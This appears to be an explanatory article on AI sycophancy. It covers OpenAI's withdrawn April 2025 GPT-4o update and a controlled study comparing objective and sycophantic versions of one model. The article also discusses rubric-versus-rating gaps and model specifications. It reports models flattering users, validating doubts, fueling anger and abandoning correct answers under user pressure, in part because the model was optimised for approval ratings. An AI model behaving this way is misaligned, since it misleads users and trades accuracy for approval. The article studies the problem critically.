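### When users approve of flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please and agree. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

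Users' ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

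*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's evaluations before the release missed the model's sycophancy, and that testers were told to look at tone and style but not sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it. The written instructions lacked the criterion that mattered, and the testers' vague overall impression turned out to be a better guide than the users' approval.

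Users also complained about the update after its release, so OpenAI didn't overrule a user preference for flattery. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, and someone can enjoy a compliment on their business plan but still dislike a chatbot that compliments every plan. The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied users' reactions to flattery in a controlled experiment. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. Two other versions were instructed to be mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. All four were about equally accurate on neutral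 knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three topics, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. The table shows each version's accuracy under pressure and how much higher people rated it than the objective version, on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
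|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the baseline more than the objective version. Extra flattery brought no significant gain over the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. It sided with the user 71.7% of the time in a benchmark where a neutral model would do so half the time.

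In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. According to a model grader, their writing improved by about 0.3 points out of 5 on average. Final quality did not detectably differ between the versions. The version that people in the discussions liked least seems to have been about as useful for writing as the others, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

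These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but collected the ratings after discussions of policy, where there was often no correct answer. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. An accurate but warmer version might have done as well as the baseline. Each discussion also lasted at most seven exchanges, which gave people little time to grow tired of agreement or to benefit from criticism.

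### What a gap between a rubric and a rating can mean

Suppose a traveler gives a plan 5 out of 5, but it scores lower under the rubric because one of the museums is closed on the day of the visit. The traveler rated the plan honestly but didn't know about the closure, which the rubric's author did, and will agree with the lower score on finding the museum closed. Now suppose the traveler gives another plan 2 out of 5 because it is nine pages long, while it earns full marks for completeness under the rubric. Here the traveler is right, and the rubric needs a criterion about length.

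The same gap in scores can therefore require opposite responses from a developer, depending on its cause. Users are the best judges of whether an answer is too long, too blunt or beside the point. A rubric written by an expert is most useful for catching errors that users can't detect.

A company could abuse this defense of rubrics to dismiss any complaint. The defense is convincing only when the rubric's author can name something the user would care about if they knew about it, such as the closed museum. The criterion "Disagrees where the user is mistaken" passes that test for someone about to sign a bad contract, but it is less clearly right for someone who wants encouragement to finish a first novel.

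### From rules to explanations

Developers have changed the documents that describe how their models should behave. Like rubrics, these documents have to cover what people will want in situations nobody foresaw. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

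OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organizes its guidance around five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles. The change is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI had already said the earlier Model Spec covered vague instructions, where a model must "fill in details autonomously".

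Both companies have in effect accepted Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument that no written specification can be complete. Their firm rules for the most serious cases also resemble the blockers in FrontierCode. But these documents describe good behavior toward everyone, and serve the developer as well as the user. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

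The changes show what two leading developers believe about written criteria, but they aren't evidence that explanations work better than rules. Developers tend to release new guidance along with new models and training methods, so a later rise in users' ratings could have many causes. The search company and METR compared existing scores with people's verdicts without changing the criteria. Such comparisons can reveal a gap, but they can't show whether a different rubric would have led to answers that users liked better.
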